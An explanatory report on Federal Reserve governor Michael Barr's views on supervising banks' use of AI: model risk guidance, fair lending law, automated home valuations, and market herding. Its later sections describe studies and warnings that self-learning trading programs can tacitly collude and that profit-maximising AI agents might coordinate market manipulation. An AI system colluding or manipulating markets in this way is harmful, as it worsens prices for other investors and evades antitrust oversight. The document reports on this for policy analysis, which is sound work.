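# Michael Barr on supervising banks' use of AI and risks to financial stability

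## Barr's supervisory role and the rules he applied to AI, 2022 to early 2025

Michael S. Barr is an American law professor and bank regulator who sits on the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. From July 2022 to the end of February 2025, he was also the Board's Vice Chair for Supervision, leading its regulation and supervision of banks. In speeches since July 2023, he has argued that banks should adopt artificial intelligence, but with controls that keep lending fair, models explainable and markets stable.

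Those speeches are not Federal Reserve policy. Barr noted in a footnote to *Furthering the Vision of the Fair Housing Act* (2023), his main statement on AI from his first years in office, that the views were his own and not the Board's. Even while he ran supervision, most of what US banks had to do about AI came from general laws and from guidance that several agencies had issued jointly, the most important of which was eleven years old when he took office.

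### The post and its limits

Barr came to the Fed from the University of Michigan, where he taught financial regulation and was dean of the public policy school. He had served as the Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions in 2009 and 2010, according to Federal Reserve History's *Michael S. Barr* (2023). Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, swore him in as vice chair for supervision on July 19, 2022. His term in that role was set to end on July 13, 2026, and his term as a governor on January 31, 2032, according to the Federal Reserve's *Michael S. Barr sworn in as Vice Chair for Supervision* (2022).

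Congress created the position of Vice Chair for Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in response to the financial crisis. Under section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, the Vice Chair develops policy recommendations for the Board, oversees the supervision of bank holding companies and the other firms under the Board's authority, and testifies to Congress twice a year. The Vice Chair cannot make a rule alone, because the Board votes on rules and the Vice Chair has one of its seven votes.

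Barr ran into that limit over bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In 2023 he led the Basel III endgame proposal, which would have made the largest banks hold more of it. At a Senate hearing that November, Senator Thom Tillis asked whether he would go ahead without consensus on the Board. Barr said he hoped for broad consensus, meaning most of its members, according to SIFMA's *Senate BHUA Hearing* (2023), a summary by the securities industry's trade association. The banks fought the proposal, Powell announced in March 2024 that the Fed would revise it, and Barr left the post without a final rule.

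On January 6, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Barr announced that he would step down as vice chair. He said in a Federal Reserve (2025) statement that a dispute over the position could be "a distraction from our mission" and that he would be more effective as a governor. During the 2024 campaign, press reports had said that Trump would try to fire or demote him, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Top Fed regulator steps down after enraging JPMorgan Chase and Republicans* (2025). Powell had replied that a president had no legal authority to do either. The statute is less clear about demotion than Powell was, because it allows a president to remove a governor for cause but does not mention taking away the vice chairmanship alone. *Questions for Governor Bowman on Bank Supervision and Regulation*, a post on the specialist blog bankregblog, still included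 the point among its questions for Barr's successor.

Barr also narrowed the choice of successor by staying on as a governor. All seven seats were full and the next was not due to open until the end of January 2026, so Trump had to pick a sitting governor or wait. He picked Michelle Bowman, who had publicly favored less stringent regulation, and she took over on June 9, 2025. Barr kept his vote and could still speak publicly, but he lost control of the supervisory agenda, and from March 2025 he spoke about AI as one governor among seven. Powell saw such changes in direction as a flaw in the post itself. He told Congress there had been "less volatility" before it existed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Powell* (2025).

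### Model risk: the guidance of 2011

Under Barr, examiners used SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, because there were no rules specific to AI. The Fed had issued it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The agencies asked the public in March 2021 how financial institutions were using AI, but SR 11-7 remained in use until 2026, when they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

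The 2011 definition of a model covers any quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs may be qualitative or based on expert judgment, as long as the output is a number. A machine-learning credit score is plainly a model, but generative AI fits less neatly because it produces text or code. A language model that drafts replies to customer complaints arguably falls outside the definition, although one that rates the complaints from 1 to 10 produces a quantitative estimate. For tools outside the definition, the agencies asked only for "a rigorous control process", in a footnote.

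Under the guidance, model risk arises mainly because a model can contain fundamental errors or people can use a sound model for a job it does not fit. The risk grows with the model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of the possible harm. The agencies' remedy is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the answer and enough standing in the bank to force a change.

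Sound development and use come first. Developers state what the model is for, check that the data are good and relevant, test the model, and document its limits. If uncertainty remains, the bank can adjust the output conservatively or give it less weight in the decision.

People who neither built the model nor depend on it then validate it. They assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and choice of variables rest on evidence and good reasoning. They monitor it in use, since customers and markets change. They also compare its outputs with what happened, for example by testing forecasts against a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The guidance calls for a review at least once a year.

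Governance is the remaining part. The board of directors decides how much model risk the bank will tolerate, and internal audit checks that the system works. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models and documents them in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model can understand how it operates.

Opaque AI makes some of these requirements much harder to meet than others. A bank can compare a model's predicted defaults with actual defaults without knowing how the model works. But it needs that knowledge to judge whether the model is conceptually sound and to write documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow. This is the practical reason for Barr's concern with explainability, which he defined in 2023 as the degree to which a bank can understand how data and variables inform its credit decisions.

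### Models that a bank buys

Many banks do not build their own AI. SR 11-7 already covered vendors' models, and in June 2023, with Barr in office, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) added joint guidance on outside suppliers of every kind. In its covering letter, SR 23-4, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), the Fed singles out relationships with financial technology companies, some of which deal directly with the bank's customers, and asks banks to understand how each arrangement works.

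The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) states the central principle that using a third party "does not diminish or remove" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including fair lending law. This is because the legal duties apply to the bank's activity, whoever performs it. A contract may entitle the bank to compensation from a supplier whose model discriminates, but the bank has still made an unlawful lending decision. If outsourcing ended the duty, a bank could avoid any consumer protection law by buying the relevant software.

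Several of the 82 comment letters asked the agencies to acknowledge that smaller banks may lack the resources to vet suppliers thoroughly, and to grant them some kind of safe harbor. The agencies answered that the guidance was relevant to every bank, though each could fit its checks to its size and to the risk of the particular relationship. That is reasonable, but it does not help a community bank whose supplier refuses to explain a proprietary credit model, except by implying that the bank should limit its use of the model or find another supplier.

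The agencies also stressed that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and creates no new requirements. The binding obligations come from the underlying statutes, and the most important of these for AI in lending concern discrimination.

### Fair lending law and a worked example

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in credit generally. While Barr was Vice Chair, supervisors enforced both laws against disparate treatment and disparate impact. The rules on disparate impact have since changed.

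Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Examples include a loan officer who demands extra paperwork from Black applicants and a bank that uses race as an input to its scoring model. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies the same neutral rule to everyone, the rule disadvantages a protected group more than others, and the lender either has no legitimate business need for it or could have met that need with less harm.

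A hypothetical bank's model does not use race as an input, but it does use whether an applicant lives in a district with many past defaults. It approves 30% of applicants from those districts and 70% of everyone else. Because housing in the city is segregated, 25% of group A and 70% of group B live in those districts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked districts | 75 approvals from 250 applicants | 210 approvals from 700 applicants |
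| Other districts | 525 approvals from 750 applicants | 210 approvals from 300 applicants |
| Total | 600 approvals from 1,000 (60%) | 420 approvals from 1,000 (42%) |

The approval ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70. Within each kind of district, the two groups have identical approval rates, so the model is not treating anyone differently by race. The entire gap comes from the district marker, which stands in for race, so leaving race out of the data did not prevent it.

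With groups this large, a gap of 18 percentage points is about eight standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap alone does not establish a violation. Employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and lenders sometimes use the same threshold, but fair lending law has no fixed cutoff. A supervisor would also ask whether the marker still helps predict default once the model has each applicant's income, debts and payment history. If it doesn't improve the prediction, the bank has no business reason to keep it.

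If the marker does help predict default, the next question is whether the bank could use something else. Suppose it replaces the marker with applicants' records of paying rent, and the new model predicts default equally well while approving 580 people in group A and 520 in group B. That raises the ratio to 0.90, and the bank would struggle to defend the old version. If accuracy fell sharply without the marker, the bank would have a real defense. The evidence may be limited, because a bank observes defaults only among people it lent to.

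The bank's conduct also raises questions, such as who chose the marker and why. If an employee picked it because it tracks race, the case is again one of disparate treatment. Other questions are whether anyone independent of the developers validated the model and, if a vendor supplied it, what the bank checked before buying it.

Barr said in his 2023 speech that Fed examiners look at outcomes, such as pricing disparities and customer complaints, and then "under the hood" at marketing, branch strategy and loan officers' discretion. If they find a pattern or practice of discrimination, the Fed refers the bank to the Department of Justice. One such referral led to the department's 2022 action against Evolve Bank and Trust over mortgage pricing.

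### The speech of July 2023

Barr gave that speech on July 18, 2023, at the Washington conference of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization. He made his case for AI before giving his warnings. He said new sources of data can provide "a window into the creditworthiness" of people who have no standard credit history. Machine learning could use those data at scale and at low cost, which would extend credit to people who otherwise cannot get it.

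The dangers Barr listed arise from the same data. A model may reproduce bias or errors in its training data, or predict badly for people whom those data underrepresent. An input may correlate with a protected characteristic but have too little to do with creditworthiness, as at the invented bank. These problems are harder to find when a model is opaque. Barr called the disparate impact test "an important tool" for keeping lending decisions fair. It is hard to see what would replace it for AI, because a model that never receives an applicant's race can still produce the result in the table.

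He also considered how advertising can discriminate before anyone applies for credit. Redlining is denying credit to neighborhoods because of who lives there. In digital redlining, an advertiser selects an audience by a trait that correlates with race, and people outside that audience never learn of the offer. Because they never apply, comparing approval rates cannot reveal their exclusion. In "reverse redlining," the advertiser steers more expensive or inferior products toward minority communities.

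Barr's example of digital redlining was the 2019 settlement between Facebook and civil rights groups, including his hosts. The settlement supports his point about advertising, but it is weaker support for his point about credit models, because Facebook is an advertising platform, not a lender, and Barr cited no case of a bank's AI model unlawfully rejecting borrowers. He acknowledged that banks were in "the early days" of adoption. He did not announce a new AI rule for lending decisions. He said that supervisors were already evaluating banks' controls over the new technologies, and cited SR 11-7 in a footnote.

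### Automated home valuations

The agencies did propose something new on home valuations. An automated valuation model estimates a property's price by computer, and a low estimate can reduce how much the borrower can borrow. If a lender will advance 80% of a home's value, an estimate of $270,000 on a $300,000 home cuts the maximum loan from $240,000 to $216,000. A model that learns from past sales can also repeat the effects of discrimination that lowered some of those prices.

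In June 2023 several agencies, including the Fed, proposed quality standards for these models. Barr told the Alliance that he was "fully supportive" of the proposal and of companion guidance on how lenders might handle requests to reconsider a doubtful appraisal. Six agencies issued the final rule on July 17, 2024, according to *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity* (2024), from the credit union regulator NCUA. The rule differed little from the proposal.

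Under the rule, mortgage originators and secondary market issuers, the firms that package mortgages into securities, must adopt policies and controls for the models they use to value a borrower's main home. Those controls must aim for a high level of confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, provide for random testing and comply with nondiscrimination laws, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity*. Unlike SR 11-7 and the third-party guidance, the rule is binding, but it is narrow and leaves each institution to design its own controls. It took effect on October 1, 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note*, 2025), seven months after Barr left the vice chairmanship.

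### Testimony to Congress

AI had little place in the agenda that Barr presented to Congress. At the House hearing of November 15, 2023, Representative Bill Foster named it among the developing risks that regulators had to manage, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Oversight of Prudential Regulators* (2024). But SIFMA's summaries of that hearing and the Senate hearing the day before record no exchange with Barr about AI. The closest remark in SIFMA's *HFSC Hearing* (2023) is his reply to a question about stablecoins, digital tokens with a value pegged to a currency. He said he wanted to foster innovation while keeping guardrails for safety and consumer protection. He was discussing crypto and other novel banking activities, so the remark is weak evidence of his position on AI.

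Barr's prepared statements in 2024 also said little about AI. In his May 15 testimony, *Supervision and Regulation* (Barr, 2024), he covered commercial property loans, capital and the lessons of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023, without mentioning AI. In his November statement, also titled *Supervision and Regulation* (Barr, 2024), he referred once to "emerging technology risks", in a passage on cybersecurity. The bank failures and the fight over capital had taken up most of his time in the post. On February 18, 2025, ten days before he stepped down, he gave a speech devoted to AI and urged regulators to approach it with "agility and flexibility", as quoted in regreport.info's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025).

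## Herding, collusion and reliance on a few AI models: the warning of February 2025 and its evidence

Barr gave his February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025), at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. In 2023 he was concerned with how one bank's model treats its borrowers. In 2025 he also asked what happens to markets when many firms use the same technology. This is harder for a bank supervisor to address, because the market as a whole may become more fragile even when every firm manages its own model sensibly.

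### The two scenarios

Barr described two hypothetical futures for generative AI and stressed that neither was a prediction. He expected elements of both to occur, at different speeds in different industries.

In the incremental scenario, AI mostly helps people do their present work better. Community banks use chatbots to give financial advice, and banks of every size use AI to detect fraud and analyze documents. The risks to finance are familiar but somewhat larger. More investors crowd into the same attractive trades, but risk managers also gain new insights. Barr saw "nothing to suggest a wholesale transformation of the balance of risks", so long as regulators and risk managers keep pace. But he thought investors might have paid for breakthroughs and would get only efficiency gains, in which case the shares of firms that had invested heavily could fall, as in the dot-com bust.

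In the transformative scenario, AI directs scientific research itself and creates new industries. Savers and businesses find each other with almost no friction, and the economy may need new institutions and markets for transactions in which AI agents take part. A few firms that control the breakthroughs may dominate. Barr added in a footnote that AI agents might collude. (He spent more time on what each scenario would do to jobs.)

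Barr gave his main financial warnings after describing both scenarios, and they do not depend on the second. He said that if AI became "ubiquitous", it could lead to herding and a concentration of risk, which might amplify market volatility. A modest tool that everyone uses can synchronize a market as well as a brilliant one can, so this problem could arise even in the incremental scenario. Barr also warned that AI agents directed to maximize profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", fueling bubbles and crashes, and that lending and investment might move to nonbanks, financial firms that are not banks and mostly face lighter regulation. He gave no probabilities or dates.

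### How a few models could move a market

Barr discussed herding again in Milan on November 16, 2026. He said that traders might all react to news alike if they relied on only a few AI models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

The process would start with ordinary news, such as a weak earnings report. Each firm's model analyzes it, and because the models were trained on much the same data, most of them recommend selling at about the same time. Some firms that would normally buy at the lower price use those models too, so the price has to fall further before anyone buys. The models then take in the lower price as new data, and some may recommend selling again.

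Barr added two ways the first step could go wrong. The models might share a flaw that makes them all misread the same harmless news, or someone might manipulate the inputs, for example by planting a false report. Human traders would disagree about whether to believe the report, which would limit the damage, but in a market that relies on three models, a manipulator would need to mislead only those three.

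An invented example shows why sharing a model matters even if the model is no worse than the people it replaces. Ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling $1 billion of bonds on a given day. They could decide independently, split evenly between two unrelated models, or all follow the same model.

| How the funds decide | Expected sales | Chance of sales of $5 billion or more | Chance that all ten sell |
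|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $1 billion | about 1 in 600 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two models, five funds on each | $1 billion | 19 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One shared model | $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Expected sales are the same in every row, and so is the risk each fund sees in its own position. Only someone who knows which funds use which model can tell the rows apart. Adding a second model makes the worst outcome a tenth as likely, but it makes a $5 billion sale more likely because either model can now cause one.

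The example is exaggerated. Real funds would give a shared model different instructions and portfolios, so it would not return the same answer to them all. The example also leaves out buyers who use no AI and might welcome the lower price.

Economists more often use "herding" for imitation, which needs no shared model. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) gives a simple case. Analysts decide in turn whether to recommend a stock, and each sees the earlier recommendations and one private signal. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the first good signal raises the probability that the stock is good from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to 84.5%. If the third analyst's signal is bad, the probability falls only to 70%, so the analyst still recommends the stock, and so does everyone afterward. Their own signals no longer affect what they do, and the group stops learning. If the stock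 is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two signals both mislead, in which case all the later analysts will be wrong.

AI can combine the two kinds of herding. In what Wang calls "echo-herding", many people rely on the same AI signal, which makes a run of identical decisions more likely. An onlooker may then mistake ten purchases based on that signal for ten independent opinions.

Barr also said in Milan that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, EconoTimes reported, so he was warning about a future market. But a portfolio manager who acts on a model's recommendation can still contribute to herding, even when placing the order personally.

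### Testing language models for herding

The most direct test of imitation, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), comes from inside the Federal Reserve System. It repeats an experiment that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009, replacing its 32 finance professionals with language models. Like Barr's speeches, the paper gives its authors' views, not the Fed's.

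The traders take turns trading one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and the earlier trades. In the first version, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so it already reflects what the crowd knows, and a trader should always follow the private signal. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and averaged their results.

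In the first version, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second, the figures were 97% and 51%. Cascades, in which a trader ignores their private signal, made up between 0 and 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the crowd.

The models' explanations make this result less reassuring. In nearly two thirds of them, the model valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one and ignored earlier trades. In one session, after a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, a model with a bad signal still valued the asset at 30 and bought. The models avoided following the crowd partly because they failed to learn from earlier trades. In the second version, herding would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions, but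 the models never did it.

Because a trading firm would want to correct this low rate of herding, Hansen and Lee ran another test in which the prompt stated when theory made herding the profitable choice. In the second version of the game, herding was now optimal in about 82% of decisions, and the models herded in 47%. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The low rate of herding is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But the prompt contained the answer, and no real firm knows in advance when the crowd is right.

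Another variation of the experiment is closer to the shared flaw Barr warned about. Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, against the usual association, and explained this in the instructions. One of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then traded the wrong way in every decision. Ten funds relying on it would all have made the same mistake without copying one another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as it had before the change, so this flaw may disappear as models improve. All four models were several generations old by the time Barr spoke in Milan.

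The experiment is weak evidence of how real markets would behave, as the economist Haoyang Liu argued when he discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed conference. In slides also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, he pointed out that almost everything an AI system knows is public, so it is unclear what its "private signal" would be or what would not count as herding. He also noted that the human benchmark dates from before 2009, and that people working with AI may behave differently from either alone. He concluded that the experiments do not support the fear of more herding.

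That is right about imitation, but Barr's version of November 2026 is mainly about common models, which Hansen and Lee expressly left aside. Traders who never look at each other will still sell together if they all consult the same model. Later slides by Lee (2026) list "model monoculture" and collusion as separate sources of correlated trading.

### Newer studies

*Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that different language models trade in widely different ways. Earlier experiments, in which AI traders steadied the market, may therefore reflect how few kinds of agent the researchers had tested. The finding partly eases Barr's concern about herding, since traders using many different models would still disagree to some extent. If one model came to dominate, the market's stability would depend heavily on which one it was.

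*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes an artificial market in which every trader was an AI system. The systems showed pronounced human-like biases, and their stated expectations translated more directly into trades than people's usually do. People often hold a view for some time without acting on it, which slows a market down. Changing the traders' instructions could steady the market, and the paper suggests that regulators might use such "cognitive guardrails". However, a regulator that gave every trader the same instructions would also make them more alike.

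Using a variety of models may not be enough either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical analysis, describes herding that comes from how agents interact rather than from what they have in common. If agents defer to each other more under stress, they can move together even when different models run them. It suggests designing the rules of interaction so that deference does not rise under stress, or dividing the agents into groups that face separate environments. If the analysis is right, the middle row of the table is too optimistic, because it assumes the two models do not influence each other.

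### Collusion without an agreement

To support his warning about collusion, Barr cited the 2024 version of a simulation study by three finance professors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that self-learning trading programs can earn cartel-level profits without communicating and without anyone intending it.

Traders are tempted to collude because buying raises the price. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at $100 is really worth $112, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4 units, the price rises to $108, and each earns $4 on each of 4 units, or $16. If each holds back and buys 3, the price rises only to $106 and each earns $18. But if one then cheats and buys 4, the cheat earns $20 and the other earns $15. Without some way of discouraging cheating, both go back to buying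 4.

Dou and colleagues built a richer version of this market. It has several informed traders, "noise" traders who buy and sell at random, investors who pay no attention to news, and a market maker who sets the price. The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible trade in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the asset's last true value and its current one. After each trade it updates one entry:

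new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimated value in the next situation)

Here α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ sets how much future profits count. At first a program often picks trades at random to explore, but later it nearly always picks the trade with the highest estimate. The program has no information that it has competitors.

The programs held back by one of two routes. The first, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial intelligence", arises when there is little random trading and there are many investors who ignore news, so the price reveals how hard the informed traders have been buying. Large trades look best after the random phase, but their estimated value falls once every program makes them. Through occasional exploration, the programs then find that small trades earn more, provided that the last price moved only moderately.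 After a large price move, big trades still earn the most, so all the programs return to them for a while, which works as a punishment. In the example, the cheat gains $2 once and then loses $2 in every round in which both traders buy 4 again, so two such rounds cost more than the cheating earned.

They call the other route "artificial stupidity", and it appears when prices are too noisy to reveal what others are doing. Suppose random traders happen to buy 6 units on a day when both informed traders buy 4 each. The price goes to $114 and each informed trader loses $8, whereas with 3 units each they would have broken even. The program sharply lowers its estimate of the large trade's profit and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the program repeats the trade until the estimate comes back down. Over time the programs discard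 too many large trades, and each profits because the others trade less.

Both kinds of collusion make prices reflect less information and make the market less liquid, meaning that trades move prices more. Both are stronger when there are fewer informed traders. Reducing random trading strengthens the first kind but weakens the second, so a regulator could not remove both just by changing how much random trading there is.

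The paper is good evidence for Barr's footnote warning of collusion among AI agents, but weaker evidence for "asset bubbles and crashes". The colluding programs trade too little, and prices move less than the news warrants, which is nearly the opposite of a rush to buy or sell. Each simulated asset also lasts for only one period, so a bubble has no time to grow. The programs are small learning tables rather than generative AI, but firms already trade with this type of learning. Dou and colleagues note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, so Barr's caveat about generative AI does not mean this risk lies only in the future.

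Whether any of this counts as collusion is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that colluding means making a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement or intent in their own abstract. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the paper's 44 pages. Dou and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that an influential earlier definition might exclude the second route. The other investors get the same worse prices whatever the behavior is called. The word matters more in court, because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and these simulations contain neither.

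Barr repeated the concern in Milan, where he said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). His fellow governor Lisa Cook has raised a similar concern but is more optimistic about detection. She said that regulators cannot fully audit the trades that algorithms make, but that AI may also help them detect manipulation and collusion, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*. Collusion that relies on punishments would be easier to detect because the punishments leave a pattern in prices, whereas a market of over-cautious programs might just look quiet.

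### Reliance on a few suppliers

Barr has discussed several kinds of concentration. In February 2025 he said that widespread use of generative AI could concentrate risk. Separately, on competition and economic power, he said that "a handful of players may dominate" if only a few firms can achieve the breakthroughs of his transformative scenario. He allowed that cheap and widely available AI could weaken that dominance, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek. In November 2026 he spoke of traders relying on a few similar models.

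Other authorities put more weight on the danger that a supplier fails. Boris Vujčić, the European Central Bank's vice president, pointed in November 2026 to financial institutions' reliance on a few technology vendors for critical services, EconoTimes reported. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed over-reliance on a few outside providers separately from the risks of AI in trading, according to Finadium's *BoE's Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses*. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, came closer to Barr's view when it warned in a 2024 report, which he cited, that widespread use of AI could make firms' modeling more uniform and markets more correlated, according to Hansen and Lee.

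Either problem can occur without the other. Two banks may use models that behave quite differently but run on one company's servers. If the servers fail, both banks lose the service. Two funds may each run a copy of the same freely available model on their own machines. They depend on no vendor from day to day, yet they may sell at the same moment. A backup supplier solves the banks' problem but doesn't help the funds if it runs the same model.

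The 2023 guidance on third parties addresses neither problem across the whole market, because it covers how each bank should manage its own suppliers. A bank can check a supplier thoroughly without learning how many competitors use the same one.

### The shift to nonbanks

Barr's last warning in February 2025 was that nonbanks, which may be "more nimble and risk-forward", could adopt AI before banks do and draw lending and investment into less regulated and less transparent parts of the financial system. Banks that fear losing business to them may then adopt AI more aggressively. Tighter controls at banks could therefore raise risk elsewhere and, through competition, at the banks themselves.

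He cited no evidence for this warning, and it is his least developed, but it fits the research on trading. Dou and colleagues had in mind hedge funds and proprietary trading firms, which the Fed does not supervise. Bank examiners might not see the ten funds in the table even if they enforced every rule they have.

Other regulators could not count on seeing them either. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the Financial Stability Board on the lack of consistent data about AI use in finance. The Board added that authorities have "an even more limited view" of lightly regulated or unregulated firms, where Barr expects the activity to go.

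## Innovation with guardrails: model risk and fair lending, April 2025 to mid-2026

On April 4, 2025, five weeks after giving up the vice chairmanship, Barr spoke in San Francisco about fintechs, technology companies that offer financial services or supply them to banks. In February he had worried that lending would shift to lightly regulated firms. Now he said that generative AI would likely enter banks through such firms. The speech, *AI, Fintechs, and Banks* (Barr, 2025), also gives his most specific account of what a bank should require of the technology.

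### Why banks held back

Barr thought banks were right to be cautious, given how heavily regulated they are. Generative AI still produced plausible falsehoods and could answer the same question differently on different days. An AI agent that can read customer data and authorize transactions is attractive to criminals, and a model may reveal private information in its answers. Banks also had problems of their own making, such as aging systems and data that each department stored separately.

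He expected most of these to become ordinary engineering and management problems. Generative AI might then be "a competitive necessity", and fintechs could make it one sooner. A fintech has new software, little time or money, and usually a single product, so it can build everything around AI from the start. A bank moves slowly but has customers, their data, their trust and a working system of controls. If a fintech takes borrowers away with a faster and cheaper loan, banks have to respond, perhaps by buying the fintech, investing in it or hiring it as a supplier. In each case the technology matures outside the banks and then enters them quickly, so Barr wanted risk managers and regulators to follow developments at firms outside the banking system.

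Barr asked banks to choose suppliers that are open about how they developed their tools and can show that they control those tools in use. He acknowledged that a fintech may not want to share its "secret sauce". The bank and the fintech should also agree on who owns the customer data and what happens if the fintech feeds it back into its own model. Otherwise, the bank's repayment records could improve a product that its competitors also use.

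Barr asked fintechs to look for bias in their training data and monitor what their models produce. He said regulators should learn the technology, try it themselves and update their standards on model risk "as appropriate". He did not propose a rule, and his influence over fintechs was indirect. Under the 2023 third-party guidance, a bank is responsible for what its suppliers do on its behalf, so a fintech that wants banks as clients has to meet their requirements. That pressure doesn't apply to fintechs that lend on their own account.

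### One loan file, two answers

Barr said that decisions in banking must be "well-controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He did not define these terms or say how much variation a bank could accept.

A bakery asks its bank for $150,000. A language model reads the tax returns, the bank statements and the owner's letter about a poor winter, then rates the loan from 1 to 10. The bank approves any loan rated 6 or higher. The model rates the loan 7 on Monday, but 5 when an employee resubmits the same file on Tuesday.

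A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness from several likely ones, so two different answers don't necessarily mean that something has broken. On Monday it happened to call the poor winter "seasonal" and on Tuesday "a decline", and the rest of each assessment followed from that wording.

The bank may be able to switch off most of the randomness. The same file should then tend to get the same rating, at least until the supplier updates the model. But Barr also complained that answers can differ between similar queries. If the employee puts the owner's letter ahead of the tax returns, the rating may still change, which would make it imprecise even if the bank can reproduce it exactly.

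Another remedy is to run the file several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the model would approve the bakery in 80% of runs. Two single runs then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A majority of five runs approves the loan about 94% of the time, and two such votes disagree only about 11% of the time. But voting doesn't reduce the disagreement for a file that the model approves in half of its runs, and the bank most needs a considered judgment on these borderline files.

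Explanations are harder to fix. The model can generate fluent reasons for both ratings, but those reasons are also generated text, so they don't reliably show what produced the ratings. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons. In an April 2026 interview with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for lending in poorer communities, Barr said that "the model said it" is not a legitimate basis for a decision under fair lending law (NCRC transcript, *Michael Barr*, 2026).

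SR 11-7, which was then in force, covered this model because it produces a number. The bank could still have checked the ratings against past defaults, because it can measure average accuracy even when the output is partly random. Independent validation is harder, because a validator who repeats the developers' tests will get somewhat different results and needs many more runs to tell an error from chance. The model also has no short list of variables whose choice the developers can justify. They can document the instructions, the settings and the model version, but not why a particular word changed the rating by two points.

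Human loan officers also disagree about borderline files, and SR 11-7 never required anyone to validate a loan officer, so it is fair to object to holding AI to a standard of perfect consistency. But a bank can ask an officer to defend a decision before a credit committee, and one officer's bad habits affect only that officer's files. The bank could limit the model to a smaller job, such as copying revenue figures out of the documents for an employee to check, and leave the rating to a conventional model. Barr saw document analysis as a way to improve underwriting, the assessment of whether to lend and on what terms.

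He repeated the test at the Singapore Fintech Festival on November 11, 2025, in *AI and Central Banking* (Barr, 2025), and said that AI developers "still struggle to some extent with all of those criteria". He also said the Fed was following the advice he had given regulators in April. Its staff were using generative AI for writing, coding and research, and the Fed was using it to translate old computer code, generate software tests and speed up its move to cloud computing. Barr reported faster delivery and better quality but gave no figures. These uses are easier to control than lending, because a programmer can run translated code to see whether it works, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

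### The model risk guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Fed numbered SR 26-2. The OCC announced it to national banks the same day in *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026).

The new guidance is narrower and looser. According to the Federal Reserve's text, the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the yearly review, so a bank now times its checks to suit the model. They also accept that examining a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, in which case a bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. This is sensible for opaque machine learning, but it requires less explanation than Barr demanded. Failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors may still act if poor control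 of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

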